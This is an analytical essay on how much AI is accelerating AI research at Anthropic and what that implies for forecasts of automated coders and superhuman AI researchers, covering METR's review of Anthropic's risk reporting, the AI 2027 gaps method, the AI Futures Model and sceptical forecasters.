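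The 25% is invented, but Cotra similarly suggests that the necessary uplift may now be about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. An uplift of 10 is like giving researchers 10 days to work for every calendar day. That is usually a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of 10, since 10 people rarely get 10 times as much done as one.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift in much the same way. Fourfold uplift means that a company would be as happy to keep its AI as to lose it and have its technical staff do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing even fourfold uplift. Cotra's estimate is therefore a much stronger claim than that engineers write code 10 times as fast.

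Cotra notes that the estimate is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because people in METR's trials and surveys tended to overestimate how much AI helped them.

### Testing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with computing power. The table shows the labour uplift needed for different versions of the formula.

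| Assumption | To double the speed of software progress | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour matters less (exponent 0.3) | 10 | 39 |
| Labour and computing power matter equally (exponent 0.5) | 4 | 9 |
| Labour matters more (exponent 0.7) | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Computing power caps the speed at four times the old rate | 5.8 | 42 |

The last row uses a different formula, speed = 4 / (1 + 1/√L)², which caps the speedup in software progress at fourfold, even with unlimited labour. Compared with Cotra's version, doubling the speed takes only a little more labour, but tripling it takes nearly five times as much. An observed doubling is therefore weak evidence about whether a cap exists at higher speeds. Davidson considers such caps plausible, and also suggests that some new algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs, in which case extra labour couldn't replace growth in training compute.

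METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

The size of the speed-up matters just as much. Suppose overall progress has doubled, AI caused 80% of the increase, and the other 20% also came through software. If software originally contributed half of all progress, it now contributes 1.5 times the original overall rate, and would contribute 0.7 times that rate without AI. AI has therefore made software progress 2.1 times as fast, which takes 4.6 times the labour. By the same calculation, the labour multiplier is about two if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and nearly eight if it is three times as fast. These figures don't include the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

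Cotra's calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show that it did, because a company can shift chips from other uses to experiments. If Anthropic did so, or hired unusually quickly, AI may have contributed less than Cotra's calculation suggests.

If a labour uplift of five or 10 is implausible, another assumption must be wrong. Perhaps AI caused less of the acceleration, labour matters more than Cotra assumes, or the index exaggerates the speed-up. Davidson argues that if progress really is faster, but AI hasn't added much labour and neither hiring nor experiment compute sped up, then research effort must produce more progress than people thought. That would also make a self-reinforcing acceleration more likely later.

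### The February staff survey

The size of the speed-up affects what Anthropic has to tell the public about risk. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and it based this mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

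The survey's lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. METR therefore concluded that the survey couldn't show the risk was very low. The survey's title and introduction also told staff that it would help rule out a dangerous level of capability, and METR thought this might have influenced their answers.

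Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey. It also criticised Anthropic for counting one of the five as a "no" when that person never directly answered the question afterwards.

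METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but for reasons from outside the report. These included METR's own evaluations and months of use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

METR identified another problem, which a better survey wouldn't have fixed. AI can speed up research dramatically before it can replace researchers. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could be much faster even though AI hadn't entirely replaced any researcher.

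### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

By August, Anthropic was estimating the speed-up directly. Its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete task-based evaluations were saturating.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

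The difference matters because two is also the figure in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, which says that AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

- **Speed:** Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
- **Cause:** The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

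METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks the threshold has now been crossed. In the filing for its stock-market listing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

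Some of the disagreement may come from using different baselines. As Benzinga describes it, Anthropic's August statement compares the current pace with what it would be without AI, while the policy compares it with the past. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has sped it up by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could then correctly say that AI had not yet doubled its speed and still meet the policy's first condition.

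The measured speed-up also depends on which past rate is used for comparison. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had a faster stretch within those 19 months, the speed-up would be smaller under the policy's definition.

AECI's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to determine whether Anthropic is above or below two. The policy could therefore require the company to act once a doubling is reasonably likely, for example when the company estimates the chance is at least 25%. Under a rule like that, the doubts in the private August report might already have been enough to require action.

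## Estimating the remaining steps from a solved benchmark to an automated researcher

AI has probably sped up Anthropic's research while people still choose the directions and judge the results. Forecasting when AI could do without those people requires estimating what AI still lacks once it has solved a benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic tried this for *AI 2027* with a method they call "benchmarks and gaps". They start from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, which their curve put in 2026. They then list what real work requires that the benchmark doesn't test, estimate how long AI will take to close each gap, and add up the times.

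The method ends at a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as that best engineer. A superhuman coder doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running, so it falls short of an automated researcher.

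### The seven gaps

Each gap has a milestone that would show AI had closed it. Each milestone includes the earlier ones, so a gap's size is the extra time AI needs after reaching the previous milestone. The table gives median sizes in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap | What AI has to be able to do | Lifland (80% interval) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
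|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long software projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests, at human cost and speed | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Do this in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects whose code has to work together | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 | 2 |
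| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that leading AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time horizon gap is one of two gaps with reasonable data behind them (the other is cost and speed). The middle of Lifland's ranges implies an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours when AI saturates RE-Bench, and a required horizon of about 89 hours. The difference is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at three months each, close to the simulated median of 18 months.

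Most of the other gap estimates are chains of guesses. For feedback loops, Jurkovic guessed that letting agents keep the best of several scored attempts adds the equivalent of four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench, and that this is about a third of the whole gap, which would make the gap 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic then assumed that AI able to do very long projects would already have closed half of that gap, and settled on three months partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work. FutureSearch's forecasters were less hopeful, because they expected AI to need a good memory for what dozens of people in an organisation want, which changes over time and isn't written down.

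### Adding up the times

Suppose AI saturates a benchmark in January 2027 and three gaps remain. Learning to handle large codebases takes four months at the current pace, learning to work from vague goals takes 12, and becoming cheap enough takes eight.

| How the gaps close | Total time |
|---|---|
| One after another | 24 months |
| All at the same time | 12 months |
| One after another, with software progress twice as fast | 16 months |
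| One after another, with the overall pace rising from 1 to 4 times today's | 13 months |

If the gaps close in parallel, the total time is the time needed to close the longest one. In the third row, software again accounts for half of AI progress, so the overall pace is 1.5 times today's. In the last row, the pace rises exponentially as the gaps close, and the total is 24 × (1 − 1/4) / ln 4.

The uncertainty in the total depends on whether the errors in the gap estimates are correlated. Suppose each gap's 80% interval runs from a third of its estimate to three times its estimate. If every gap is off by the same factor, the total's interval is 8 to 72 months. If the errors are independent, the interval is roughly 14 to 60 months, and the median rises from 24 to about 29 because a gap that overruns can add far more months than one that closes early can save.

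Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps. They added up the times needed to close each gap instead of letting the gaps close in parallel, but made some gaps small to allow for overlap. For example, they allowed little more than a month for learning to handle parallel projects, because an AI that can manage huge codebases probably has most of the necessary skills already. Their simulation also has AI speeding up the work. By the end, AI makes algorithmic progress 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's median estimate and 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's.

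The resulting medians for a superhuman coder were 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% interval ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

### Criticisms and corrections

Running thousands of simulations can make guesses look like measurements. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, but say this is necessary because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That is a fair reason to guess, but the choice of forecaster matters a great deal, since FutureSearch's estimates of the gaps add up to more than twice Jurkovic's.

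Another criticism is that the assumed shape of the time horizon curve drives the result. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. In the gaps method this matters little, since five doublings starting at three months take 12 months instead of 15. It matters far more in the simpler method published alongside it, which just extends the 80% horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025 to the 10 working years that Lifland thought a superhuman coder might need on METR's tasks. Without any help from AI, Lifland's median doubling time of 4.5 months gives these dates:

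| Each doubling takes | Date of a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | April 2028 |
| The same time | April 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | March 2039 |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, the required horizon has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it from 10 years to 1,200, the top of Lifland's range, delays the date by only four months. In May 2025 Lifland replaced the fixed probability of such growth with one that rises as horizons get longer. Lifland puts significantly more weight on the gaps method because it explicitly models the differences between benchmarks and real work.

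The list of gaps may also be incomplete. The "other gaps" row allows for this, but nobody can confidently estimate the size of an unknown gap. Lifland worried about underestimating "work that is hard to even describe as 'tasks'", which would include much of what a research manager does.

The model also had mistakes. Following suggestions from Peter Johnson, Lifland's May revision moved the gaps median 15 months later, to March 2030, mostly because it better accounted for software improvements getting harder to find. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a programming error. In their example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have made progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error had moved the median about nine months earlier. Lifland also found a flaw in the reasoning about the cost and speed gap. Fixing it would have lengthened that gap from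 seven months to between 0.7 and 1.9 years.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* covered the steps after the superhuman coder in a separate *Takeoff Forecast*. The next milestone in that forecast is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) combined this forecast with the one for the superhuman coder. It calculates dates for a series of milestones from inputs that include projections of a leading company's computing power and human workforce, and estimates of how much AI helps and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

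The model has three stages:

- **Automating coding:** This stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute this takes.
- **Automating research taste:** Research taste is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher, which is the new model's definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).
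- **Self-improvement:** AI now improves itself without human researchers. With Lifland's median settings, better taste alone would not make progress accelerate without limit, because each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster instead.

The time horizon has no direct effect after the first stage. The length of the second stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows research.

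With Lifland's median settings, the new model moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. A smaller projected boost from AI before coding is fully automated accounted for about two of those five years. Updated parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about another year.

The result still depended heavily on the time horizon. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, a purely exponential trend delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034, but if the doubling time was about four months, the forecast was 2030.

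In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives to extrapolating time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift minus one, since an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently two, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

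All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's estimates. AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views. Comparing real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario gave another rough check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and later at 75%, which would mean an automated coder in mid-2027.

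Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

### A simpler model without the time horizon

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model too complex and too sensitive to the time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Kwa's alternative, which cuts the number of parameters from 33 to eight and leaves the time horizon out. It has two equations:

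- f = σ(v × ln(C × S / E))
- rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here f is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do, C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further growth automates the rest. In the second equation, L is human labour. Dividing it by 1 − f means that if AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into the other half. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and the higher β is, the faster software improvements get harder.

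The model takes projections of labour and computing power and outputs the share of tasks that are automated, software efficiency and research output over time. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do between 25% and 50% of tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, these two growth rates imply that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year.

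Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. In the middle of that range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 490,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows at a steady rate of 13-fold a year, that takes 5.1 years, with 2.7 and 7.5 years at the ends of the range. The full model also includes AI's help, diminishing returns and slower growth in computing power after 2029, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

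Kwa made several assumptions that delay automation, including that AI never reaches 100% of tasks. Even so, AI research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The automation dates are most sensitive to v and β, and 99% automation comes after 2036 only if both are unfavourable. But Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, and it is hard to test against past data because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model also treats research taste and coding as one skill, so it would poorly describe an AI that codes very well but chooses bad experiments.

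### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

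METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. Its figures imply that AI has sped up progress about 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of dating a SAR:

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
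| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep accelerating its own software progress | Some time in 2027 |
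| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods rely on the same recent data from Anthropic. The last method is also fragile because it keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and a result that unlikely may mean the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

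They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that they might have made modelling errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. They also noted that staff may overstate their uplift. They tried to explain why the earlier model was wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

### Forecasters who expect slower progress

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI explains most of the speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

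This alone changes less than it seems to, because METR's 80% figure already allows for other causes speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2. Experiment compute would matter as much as AI only if it had grown by much more than that, or if the total speed-up were smaller than METR thinks.

Tadepalli also argues that the uplift needed to explain the acceleration is implausibly large. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. This assumes that a sevenfold speed-up is worth 7², or 49, times as many people. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of the team to keep AI, which by the same rule implies a speed-up of about 1.3. Tadepalli estimates that this uplift makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though the true effect was probably somewhat larger.

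OpenAI asked for a comparison of frontier models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the answer excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave. It also describes a different company. Still, combining this lower uplift with a doubling of experiment compute gives a total speed-up of about 1.4 times, which is within the range METR considers plausible. METR's public evidence therefore can't rule out Tadepalli's explanation.

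Tadepalli adds that Google's models have recently caught up on benchmarks, although Google's research automation figures look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance were decisive, Google should have fallen further behind. Even a SAR might not soon master every other field, because it could still need data that is slow to collect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, takes a position in between and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

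### The assumption that moves the date most

The assumption with the largest reported effect in these models is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR found that changing this assumption in the original AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder by about two decades.

The November forecast depends mainly on how much AI is speeding up research now. If the total speed-up at Anthropic were only a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI still caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.2, which is what Lifland and colleagues assumed for May. Anthropic would then be about six months behind their forecast. AI's contribution would also be growing more slowly than they assumed, which could delay a SAR by much more than six months.
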